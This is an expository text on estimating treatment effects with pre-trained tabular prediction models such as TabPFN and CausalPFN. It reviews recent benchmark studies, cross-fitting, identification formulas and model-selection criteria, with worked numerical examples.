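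Stith and colleagues also ran their own comparison on simulated data based on Robert LaLonde's evaluation of an American job-training programme, with earnings as the outcome. One version compares the trainees with people from the Current Population Survey (CPS), and the other with people from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). The survey members differ greatly from the trainees, so confounding is strong. For individual effects, a T-learner that AutoML had tuned for up to 15 minutes per model had the best average rank, 1.40, and CausalPFN was close behind at 1.75. CausalPFN took 18 seconds and the T-learner took half an hour. Do-PFN and CausalFM shrank their estimates so far towards zero that they missed about 90% of the average effect.

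### One effect, five sets of records

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) separated the choice of method from what the data record. The researchers simulated 40 populations, each with 50 features and another variable, U, that confounds the treatment and the outcome. The treatment affects the outcome only through a mediator, M. A randomised instrument affects who receives the treatment, and two measurements record U with errors. The researchers then hid different columns from the estimators but kept the people, their outcomes and the true effects the same.

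Their main error measure is the mean squared error of the estimated effects, which is the sum of the squared error in the average effect and the error in how effects vary around that average. Suppose two people have true effects of 1 and 3, and a method estimates 3 for both. The mean squared error is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. The estimated average is too high by 1, which contributes 1² = 1, and missing the difference between the two people contributes the other 1.

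The table gives the mean squared error with 1,024 training cases. The TabPFN column gives the error of the best estimator that combined TabPFN with a formula suited to the records.

| Recorded besides the 50 features | TabPFN with formula | CausalPFN | Do-PFN | CausalFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 0.143 | 0.208 | 0.360 | 0.233 |
| Mediator | 0.154 | 0.485 | 0.368 | 0.551 |
| Instrument | 0.336 | 0.518 | 0.371 | 0.258 |
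| Two noisy measurements of the confounder | below 0.233 | 0.243 | 0.347 | 0.240 |

CausalPFN and Do-PFN have no special method for the last three rows. The researchers withheld the mediator and gave both models the other extra columns as ordinary features.

The correct formula depends on which variables the data include. When the data include U, the difference between two predictions is enough to estimate the effect, and the DR-learner improves on that estimate. When they include M instead, a plug-in estimate that uses M as a feature misses the whole effect, as happened with website visits in the second coupon shop. Because U is hidden, any difference that estimate does find comes from confounding.

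Two other predictions together give the effect. The first is how much M changes with the treatment, which nothing confounds in this simulation. The second is how much the outcome changes with M among people with the same treatment, which is unconfounded because U affects M only through the treatment. Here the treatment raises M by 1 and each unit of M raises the outcome by τ(w), so the total effect is their product, τ(w).

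The noisy measurements present the same difficulty as the test score in the wage simulation, which removed only part of the confounding by ability. A second measurement with independent errors makes it possible to correct for the noise. Call the two measurements Z and V. For each treatment value x, the analyst looks for a function hₓ that satisfies

E[Y | Z, X = x, W = w] = E[hₓ(V, w) | Z, X = x, W = w]

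at every value of Z. Both sides are ordinary predictions. Under further assumptions about the measurements, the average of h₁(V, w) − h₀(V, w) among people with features w is the conditional average effect.

The ratio used with an instrument can be very sensitive to errors when the instrument has little effect on treatment. Suppose the instrument raises the probability of treatment by 0.3 and the outcome by 0.15, so the effect is 0.5. Overestimating the change in the outcome by 0.03 gives 0.18/0.3 = 0.6. If the instrument raised the probability of treatment by only 0.02, the true change in the outcome would be 0.01, and the same mistake would give 0.04/0.02 = 2. When Jung and colleagues severely weakened the instrument, the mean squared error of the TabPFN ratio rose to 19 million. The published standard deviation implies that nearly all of this error came from one of the 40 populations.

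CausalFM had the lowest error with an instrument, 0.258, but it cannot have learned much about who benefits more. The true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a method that gave everyone the true average would have an error of about 0.25. CausalFM's error was 0.253 with the severely weakened instrument, which suggests that it made little use of the instrument even before it was weakened.

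Jung and colleagues also changed the simulated populations to test whether the estimates would change correctly. Reversing the influence of U on the outcome leaves the treatment effect unchanged, but CausalPFN's estimates changed considerably. Doubling the influence of M doubles the treatment effect, but Do-PFN's estimates did not change accordingly. The estimators that combined TabPFN with an explicit formula generally had smaller errors in both tests.

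In a fifth version, the data contained neither U nor any variables that could make up for its absence. The errors of CausalPFN and the TabPFN learners rose sharply, as expected when the effect is not identified. For a yes-or-no outcome, however, the data still limit the effect to a range. In the shop that never recorded loyalty, 31% of all customers had a coupon and bought something, and 19% bought something without one. Nobody knows what the half without coupons would have done with one, so if everyone had a coupon, between 31% and 81% would buy. By the same reasoning, if nobody had one, between 19% and 69% would buy. The effect therefore lies between 0.31 − 0.69 = −0.38 and 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. These limits depend only on the distribution of the recorded data, which a predictive model learns, and TabPFN estimated such limits more accurately than the other predictors in the test.

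### Job training, and trials with no effect

Jung and colleagues then used six benchmarks based on real data. One, the 2016 version of the ACIC competition, adds simulated treatments and outcomes to features from a study of pregnancies. Two others use the LaLonde data, one with the PSID comparison group and the other with the CPS comparison group.

The last three come from real randomised trials and use outcomes that the original researchers measured before treatment began. A treatment cannot change the past, so its true effect on these outcomes is zero for everyone. One trial compared two drug regimens for HIV, and the outcome is the patients' immune cell count before treatment. The other two offered unemployed people in Pennsylvania and Illinois a bonus for finding work, and the outcome is their earlier earnings.

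The table shows the mean squared errors of seven of the ten methods, in millions of squared dollars for the LaLonde data and in squared standard deviations of the outcome for the three trials. CFRNet is a neural network that summarizes the features in a way that makes the treated and untreated groups look alike, then uses that summary to predict treated and untreated outcomes separately.

| Method | ACIC 2016 | LaLonde PSID | LaLonde CPS | HIV | Pennsylvania | Illinois |
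|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, S-learner | 1.25 | 415 | 74.6 | 0.0008 | 0.0015 | 0.0062 |
| TabPFN, X-learner | 1.11 | 456 | 145 | 0.0232 | 0.0237 | 0.0213 |
| TabPFN, DR-learner | 1.17 | 42.8 | 15.3 | 0.0159 | 0.0247 | 0.0153 |
| CausalPFN | 3.24 | 44.0 | 11.2 | 0.0146 | 0.0166 | 0.0051 |
| Do-PFN | 31.5 | 373 | 80.6 | 0.0203 | 0.0177 | 0.1249 |
| CausalFM | 23.6 | 423 | 85.6 | 0.0053 | 0.0023 | 0.0016 |
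| CFRNet | 11.4 | 18.4 | 18.7 | 0.0660 | 0.1094 | 0.0167 |

TabPFN-based estimators had the lowest errors on ACIC 2016, the HIV trial and the Pennsylvania trial. CFRNet had the lowest error on the PSID data, CausalPFN on the CPS data and CausalFM on the Illinois trial. Some of these leads are small. On the CPS data, for example, CausalPFN beat the DR-learner by only about one standard error.

The method of turning predictions into effects mattered at least as much as the predictor. When TabPFN made all the predictions, the typical error on the PSID data (the square root of the figure in the table) was about $6,500 for the DR-learner and $20,400 for the S-learner. The X-learner was the most reliable choice in Zhang and colleagues' simulations but the worst of all ten methods on both LaLonde data sets. The DR-learner came second on both, but it ranked last for individual effects in Stith and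 colleagues' comparison, which used AutoML and the same two surveys. An analyst with real data does not know the true effects, so they cannot compare the learners' errors in this way. Predictive accuracy cannot determine which learner to use either, because all the learners can use the same predictor.

The trials with no effect use real data, and the right answer is certain. But a method that always estimated zero would get a perfect score. An S-learner's estimates are close to zero whenever the treatment hardly improves the prediction, and CausalFM shrank its estimates almost to zero in Stith and colleagues' comparison. These two methods came first in the three trials, but both did badly on the LaLonde data, where the effects are large. The trials also randomised the treatment, so they do not test whether a method can remove confounding.

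### Whether probability is enough

Causal foundation models learn from pairs of settings, one observed and one altered, and their training uses only ordinary probability. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) argue in *Position* that all causal inference can work this way. They object to the widespread view, which they trace largely to Pearl, that causal questions require special tools such as do-notation. In their account, an analyst only has to write down a joint probability distribution for every setting of interest and calculate the answer from it.

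Their main example is aspirin. People with worse headaches take more of it, and the simulated data follow the equations

dose = severityᵃ × noise

duration = severityᵇ / doseᶜ × noise.

In one version, where a = 1.5, b = 2.68 and c = 1, people who took twice the dose had headaches that lasted about 55% longer, even though doubling everyone's dose would halve the duration.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues add a second set of variables for the altered setting, in which someone assigns the dose, and link the two settings with three assumptions.

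1. Initial severity has the same distribution in both settings.
2. In the altered setting, the dose does not depend on severity.
3. Duration depends on dose and severity in the same way in both settings.

The records now provide information about the altered setting, and standard probability theory gives the expected duration at any assigned dose t:

Σ_z E[duration | dose = t, severity = z] P(severity = z).

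This is the adjustment formula, derived without a do( ).

One can reply that the three assumptions are the causal content, whatever notation expresses them. In the earlier example, students' hours of study determine their grades, and the records give both P(grade | hours) and P(hours | grade). If a teacher then adds a few points to every grade, and the modeller assumes that P(hours | grade) stays the same, the model will predict that the students studied longer. Probability theory does not rule out that assumption, and the original records cannot show which distribution carries over. To choose, the modeller has to know that studying affects grades and not the reverse, which a causal graph records with an arrow from hours to grades.

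Mlodozeniec and colleagues concede much of this. They write that "significant modelling assumptions are necessary" and that graphs which describe the observed data equally well can imply different effects of interventions. They consider the dispute mostly semantic. People who say that statistics cannot answer causal questions usually mean the statistics of the recorded variables alone, and both sides agree that those are not enough. Their remaining claim is that causal notation is a convenient but optional shorthand for certain joint distributions.

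Writing out the joint distribution helps with questions about one person because it lets the analyst choose which sources of chance the real and imagined settings share. Suppose a friend took aspirin for a headache and wonders whether a larger dose would have ended it sooner. The standard method keeps every source of chance the same in both settings. That makes sense for her weight and general health, but not for random variation in how much of the drug each tablet contains, since she would have taken different tablets.

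TabPFN, by contrast, models only the setting that produced the table. An analyst who estimates an effect from its predictions adds a second setting, in which someone sets X, and assumes that P(Y | X, W) is the same in both. CausalPFN's developers made this assumption for every artificial process used to train it, so anyone who uses CausalPFN accepts that assumption too.

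## Does better prediction give better estimates of average effects?

Many decisions, such as whether a health service should offer a drug to everyone or to no one, depend only on the treatment's average effect. Estimators such as AIPW and TMLE calculate this effect from two sets of predictions, one for the outcome and one for the treatment, so better predictions ought to give better estimates. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using TabPFN for both sets. The estimates based on TabPFN were usually more accurate than those based on regressions, random forests or ensembles, which are weighted averages of several models. But other simulations from the same year show that the model with the lowest prediction error can give a badly biased estimate.

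### Four confounders in disguise

Weckstein and colleagues' first study uses invented data with four independent confounders, C₁ to C₄, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If S is their sum, then

log-odds of treatment = −1 + 0.56·S

Y = 120 + 6·X + 3·S + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 6. The treatment X raises the outcome by 6 for everyone. Confounding is strong, since the equations imply that treated people score about 11.5 higher than untreated people on average.

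In the simple version, the models receive the four confounders, and ordinary regressions have the right form. In the complex version, they receive four transformed columns, such as exp(C₁/2) and (C₂ + C₄ + 20)². These columns determine the original confounders, so adjusting for the columns still removes all confounding. The effect is identified in both versions, but in the complex one a model has to learn complicated curves and interactions to estimate it.

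The table shows results for TMLE with cross-fitting and 1,200 cases. Bias is a percentage of the true effect, and coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true effect. Mitra is another network trained on artificial tables.

| Source of the predictions | Bias, simple | Coverage, simple | Bias, complex | Coverage, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1% | 98% | 6% | 93% |
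| Mitra | 1% | 96% | 3% | 94% |
| Most flexible ensemble | 1% | 95% | 12% | 69% |
| Lightweight ensemble, including regressions | 1% | 95% | 18% | 42% |
| Random forest | 9% | 84% | 19% | 47% |
| Parametric regression | 1% | 96% | 30% | 5% |

Only the two pre-trained networks did well in both versions. In the complex version, the regressions' standard errors were accurate, but their estimates were 1.8 points from the truth on average, and their intervals extended only about 1 point either side of the estimate.

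More data widened the gap. With 5,000 cases, TabPFN's bias fell below 2%, while the ensembles' was still 8% to 10%. Coverage for the conventional methods tended to get worse as the sample grew, because their bias shrank more slowly than their standard errors. For the most flexible ensemble, the bias was about 1.4 standard errors with 1,200 cases, and a bias of 8% would be about two standard errors with 5,000.

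A common check would not have revealed the problem. Analysts often test a treatment model by weighting each person by the inverse of the estimated probability of the treatment they received, then comparing the two groups' average features. Weighting with the parametric regression seemed to balance the four recorded columns well, but the groups still differed in the original confounders.

### Real features, simulated treatments

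The second study uses the real features of 4,802 mothers and children from the pregnancy study behind the ACIC 2016 benchmark. Weckstein and colleagues simulated treatments and outcomes in 44 settings, varying the shape of the equations, the strength of confounding and how much the effect differed between people. They drew 50 samples of 1,000 cases for each setting. The average effect is identified in 35 of the settings. In the other nine, positivity fails because some kinds of people never receive the treatment.

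With TMLE and cross-fitting, TabPFN had the lowest root mean squared error in all 35 settings. Its average bias was 0.8%, compared with 1.6% for the next best method. The parametric regression's intervals usually had adequate coverage here, but they were more than four times as wide as TabPFN's.

In this study, the plug-in estimate, which averages the differences between TabPFN's predictions, had a bias of about 1%, the same as AIPW and TMLE. Weighting by the estimated probability of treatment gave a bias of 7%. TabPFN predicted these outcomes so well that AIPW and TMLE had little left to correct. In the first study, the plug-in estimate was generally worse than the doubly robust ones.

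Weckstein and colleagues' results concern only estimation, because the recorded features were enough to remove confounding in every setting. The researchers also left out mediators, colliders and instruments, any of which an analyst might include by mistake.

### Memorising who was treated

TabPFN needed cross-fitting in small samples. Without it, TabPFN's intervals covered the true effect only 66% of the time in the simple version of the first study, with 200 cases. Cross-fitting raised coverage by 27.5 percentage points in that version and by 41.5 points in the complex version.

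Without cross-fitting, TabPFN predicted each person's treatment from a table that included that treatment. Weckstein and colleagues measured the predictions' AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen treated person above a randomly chosen untreated one. The AUC was 0.95 to 0.97 for people in the table, but 0.70 to 0.72 for people left out of it. The equations imply that even the true probabilities of treatment would have an AUC of only about 0.76, so the higher figures come from memorisation.

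Memorisation undermines the correction that makes an estimator doubly robust. If a treated person had a 25% chance of treatment, AIPW should multiply the error in their predicted outcome by a weight of 4. A model that has memorised the treatment might estimate that chance at 95%, which would reduce the weight to 1.05. If everybody's weight is close to 1, the correction no longer adjusts for differences between the groups, and the standard error is too small. TabPFN's standard errors were less than half the size they should have been.

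In the second study, TabPFN without cross-fitting separated treated from untreated people almost perfectly. This reduced coverage to 58% for TMLE and 85% for AIPW. TMLE did worse because it adjusts each person's predicted outcomes both with and without treatment, whereas AIPW corrects only the prediction for the treatment status the person actually had. If an untreated person's estimated probability of treatment is 0.025, the lowest value the researchers allowed, TMLE multiplies its adjustment to their predicted outcome under treatment by 1/0.025, or 40. Cross-fitting fixed the problem for both estimators.

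In the first study, memorisation decreased quickly as the sample grew. With 1,200 cases, cross-fitting even made TabPFN's intervals slightly too wide in the simple version.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

TabPFN did much worse in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Mourao, Hajage and colleagues, 2026), which used outcomes with only two values. One simulation was based on patients at risk of pancreatitis after an endoscopic procedure, and a surgical cut changed their risk of a bad outcome by 6.2 percentage points. The other was based on women who had surgery for breast cancer, and chemotherapy changed their risk by 10.1 points. The data again included every confounder. The table gives the size of the average error, in percentage points, and the coverage with 1,000 patients.

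| Method | Error, pancreatitis | Coverage | Error, breast cancer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 6.0 | 19% | 10.5 | 20% |
| TabPFN, S-learner | 2.6 | 88% | 3.6 | 86% |
| TabPFN, T-learner | 1.2 | 94% | 1.1 | 92% |
| TabPFN, weighting | 0.3 | 95% | 1.6 | 91% |
| Logistic regression, plug-in | 0.7 | 95% | 0.4 | 95% |
| CausalPFN | 3.1 | 54% | 2.0 | 68% |

The S-learner's average error was about 40% of the effect in the first simulation and 35% in the second. With the same predictor, the T-learner's error was less than half as large. One would expect this pattern from regularisation bias. Based on the published probabilities for the pancreatitis data, leaving the treatment out of the best possible model would increase the squared error by only about 2%. In Weckstein and colleagues' first study, the increase would be about 17%, and they also used separate outcome models for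 the two groups.

Logistic regression had a smaller error than either TabPFN plug-in estimate, even though it left out interactions that the data contained. Mourao and colleagues used an older version of TabPFN and did not test it with AIPW or TMLE. Their results therefore give no reason to doubt TabPFN as part of a doubly robust estimator, but they show that a strong general-purpose predictor can give a poor plug-in estimate even when no confounder is hidden.

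### How errors in the two models combine

Cao (2026), in *When Prediction Error Is Not Enough*, asks whether the prediction errors of the outcome and treatment models indicate how wrong the estimated effect will be. The estimator is double machine learning. As before, m(W) and e(W) are the average outcome and treatment among cases with features W, and θ is the effect. The fitted models make errors

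Δm = m̂(W) − m(W) and Δe = ê(W) − e(W).

Let v = X − e(W) be the variation in the treatment that the features do not explain, and let u be the noise in the outcome. The two residuals are then

X − ê(W) = v − Δe

Y − m̂(W) = θv + u − Δm.

One can rewrite the second line as θ(v − Δe) + u − (Δm − θΔe). Regressing it on the first line gives θ plus an error:

θ̂ − θ = Σ(v − Δe)(u − (Δm − θΔe)) / Σ(v − Δe)².

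With cross-fitting, the noise in a case is unrelated to the models' errors for that case. Every product that involves v or u in the numerator then averages to zero. What remains is

bias ≈ E[Δe·(Δm − θΔe)] / (Var(v) + E[Δe²]).

The numerator is the second-order remainder, a product of two errors. The term Δm − θΔe is the error in g(W), the part of the outcome that does not come from the treatment. The bias is therefore large when the models miss the same thing in both the treatment and g(W). If these two errors are unrelated, the bias is near zero even when both are large. Prediction error measures the sizes of Δe and Δm separately, not whether they coincide.

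Cao simulated 500 data sets of 1,000 cases each, with ten features and a true effect of 1. The treatment and the outcome both include a term equal to 0.3 times the product of the fourth and fifth features. In the table, prediction error is the mean squared difference between the predictions and the true functions on new cases.

| Method | Prediction error, treatment | Prediction error, outcome | Bias | Coverage |
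|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.121 | 0.846 | 0.107 | 19% |
| Additive model | 0.094 | 0.331 | 0.058 | 55% |
| XGBoost | 0.169 | 0.412 | −0.012 | 88% |
| XGBoost, cross-fitted | 0.191 | 0.470 | −0.006 | 93% |

The additive model predicted both the treatment and the outcome best, but its bias was about ten times that of cross-fitted XGBoost. It fits a separate curve for each feature, so it cannot represent the product of two features, and most of that product acts like an unrecorded confounder even though both features are in the data. The remainder accounts for the bias. The average of Δe·Δm was 0.163, so the formula gives (0.163 − 0.094)/(1 + 0.094) = 0.063, close to the observed 0.058.

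Cross-fitting improved the estimated effect, even though it made XGBoost's predictions slightly worse because each model learned from only 800 cases. Without cross-fitting, XGBoost fit some of the noise in its own training cases. The remainder, which Cao measured on new cases, then accounted for only about half of the bias.

Even the correct remainder is only weakly related to the error in any one data set. For cross-fitted XGBoost, its correlation with the actual error was 0.24, because most of that error is ordinary sampling noise. An analyst with real data also cannot calculate the remainder, because it depends on the true functions.

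### When predictions replace the outcome

Prediction errors matter in another way when researchers cannot afford to measure everyone's outcome. In trials of cash payments to poor households, for example, they may survey a few people, train a model to predict consumption from mobile phone records, and use its predictions as the outcome for everyone else. *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (Reich, 2026) explains why an accurate model can miss the effect of the payments.

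Suppose a person's actual outcome in a given period is

a + p + s + θX,

where a is the population average, p is the person's lasting difference from it, s is a temporary fluctuation, and θ is the effect of the treatment X. Reich writes the model's prediction as

a + b·p + c·s + d·θX + noise.

The coefficients b, c and d measure how much of each component the model picks up. Because the trial assigns X at random, comparing predictions for treated and untreated people gives d·θ instead of θ. Only d matters for the effect, but accuracy among untreated people depends on b, c and the noise:

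R² = (b·Var(p) + c·Var(s))² / [(b²·Var(p) + c²·Var(s) + Var(noise))·(Var(p) + Var(s))].

In Reich's simulations, the standard deviation is 1,400 for lasting differences and 600 for fluctuations, and the treatment effect is 200. If a model uses only the wealth of each person's neighbourhood, and this captures the lasting differences p perfectly (b = 1, c = d = 0), its R² is 1,400²/(1,400² + 600²) = 84%. But its estimated effect is zero, because a cash payment doesn't move anyone to a richer neighbourhood. A model that captures only the fluctuations and the effect (b = 0, c = d = 1) has an R² of 16% and recovers the full effect.

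Across the simulations, R² had almost no relationship with the share of the effect recovered. This is largely because Reich tried every combination of b, c and d, which made d unrelated to b and c. In real models, all three may rise together. The simulations show that a model can predict accurately and still miss the effect, but not how often this happens.

Estimating d requires a trial with measured outcomes, which the researchers were trying to avoid. Reich suggests using c as a guide to d. If the surveys cover the same untreated people twice, regressing the change in the prediction on the change in the actual outcome gives c, because lasting differences between people cancel out. A model that follows temporary changes seems more likely to respond to a treatment than one that relies on fixed characteristics. If c and d were equal, dividing the estimated effect by c would correct it, but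 Reich calls the relationship between c and d a conjecture that needs testing on real data.

### Choosing a model by its estimated effects

Analysts usually choose among models by their prediction error on held-out cases, but the model with the lowest error can give worse estimates of a treatment's effects. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (Doutreligne and Varoquaux, 2025) gives the example of a treatment that prevents deaths mainly among the sickest patients, few of whom go untreated. A random forest predicts deaths better overall than a linear model, but its effect estimates are worse because it is inaccurate for the sickest patients who go untreated.

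They compare several criteria that aim at the effect itself. The most successful is the R-risk,

E[((Y − m(W)) − (X − e(W))·τ̂(W))²],

where τ̂(W) is the effect that a candidate model implies for people with features W. This is the quantity that the R-learner minimises, but here the analyst calculates it on held-out data to compare models of any kind. Since Y − m(W) equals (X − e(W))·τ(W) plus noise, the R-risk equals

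E[e(W)(1 − e(W))·(τ(W) − τ̂(W))²] + a constant.

The R-risk is the squared error in the estimated effects, plus a constant that is the same for every candidate. The squared error is weighted most heavily for people who could easily have had either treatment.

For the randomly assigned coupon that raised purchases from 49% to 51%, prediction error and the R-risk can rank two models differently. Model A predicts 50% for everyone, and model B predicts 54% without a coupon and 56% with one. Model A has the lower prediction error even though it shows no effect, because it adds only 0.0001 to the lowest possible squared error, while model B adds 0.0025. Model B has the lower R-risk because it gets the effect exactly right. But the two R-risks differ by only 0.0001, which is about one standard error with 10,000 test customers, so detecting a small effect still takes a lot of data even though the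 R-risk measures the right quantity.

Doutreligne and Varoquaux tested the criteria on simulated outcomes, using invented features and three sets of real ones. The table shows how much larger the squared error in the estimated effects was for the selected model than for the best candidate.

| Data | Selected by R-risk | Selected by prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Invented features, strong overlap | 1% | 10% |
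| ACIC 2016 | 0.1% | 1% |
| ACIC 2018 | 1% | 20% |
| Twin births | 0.05% | 1% |

The R-risk was the best criterion on average, even though m and e had to be estimated. In two of the four rows, however, choosing by prediction error led to a loss of only 1%. The candidates for the real features were all gradient boosting models with different settings, so they may have performed similarly.

Every criterion became less reliable when treated and untreated people differed greatly. On two of the data sets, agreement with the true ranking of the models fell from about 0.9 to 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the effect was very large compared with the other variation in outcomes, prediction error weighted by the probability of treatment did slightly better than the R-risk.

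### Which prediction errors matter

Extremely accurate predictions guarantee accurate effect estimates if the effect is identified and positivity holds. Let r₁ and r₀ be a model's errors in predicting the average outcome with and without treatment for people with the same features. The error in their estimated effect is r₁ − r₀, whose square is at most 2r₁² + 2r₀², so it approaches zero as r₁ and r₀ do.

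The guarantee is weak for realistic models, because ordinary accuracy weights r₁² and r₀² by the share of people in each group. If 99% of the sickest patients receive the treatment, the error for the untreated ones gets a weight of 1%. Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2023) use a bound of this kind in *How to select predictive models for causal inference?*, an earlier version of their paper. If every probability of treatment is between 0.01 and 0.99, the squared error in the effects could be up to 200 times the avoidable part of the prediction error. Two models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore give very different estimates of the effects.

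Weckstein and colleagues' results are compatible with Cao's for a similar reason. In the complex version of the first study, the sum S affects both the treatment and the outcome, so a model that fails to reconstruct S makes related errors in predicting both. TabPFN reconstructed S better than the other models did, which reduced the errors that cause bias. Cao's additive model had a low total error because it fitted the individual curves well, but most of what it missed was a confounder.

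Bach, Schacht and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Tuning for Causal Inference with Double Machine Learning*, found that prediction error is still a useful guide. They used 1,600 data sets from 16 simulated processes and combined the errors of the two models into a single measure:

treatment model's error × (treatment model's error + outcome model's error),

where each error is a root mean squared error on held-out data. This version is for a constant effect, and they used a similar product when effects varied. Choosing the algorithm with the lowest combined error gave the most accurate effects on average. In a separate simulation, algorithms left on their default settings had higher combined errors and more biased effects than tuned ones. Among well-tuned algorithms, though, the differences in combined error were mostly noise, and the lowest did not always go with the best estimate.

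The combined measure depends on the size of the errors, not on whether they coincide. On Cao's figures, it would select the additive model. The measure is more useful for ruling out poor models than for choosing among good ones.

Prediction error was also a poor guide to whether to assume the same effect for everyone. Among Bach and colleagues' data sets where the effect was the same for everyone, assuming so gave the more accurate estimate in nearly 60% but the lower prediction error in only 33%.

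Neither prediction error nor the R-risk can be used to detect a missing confounder. In the first coupon shop, if nobody recorded loyalty, the R-risk is lowest for an estimated effect of 0.24, although the coupon's true effect is zero.
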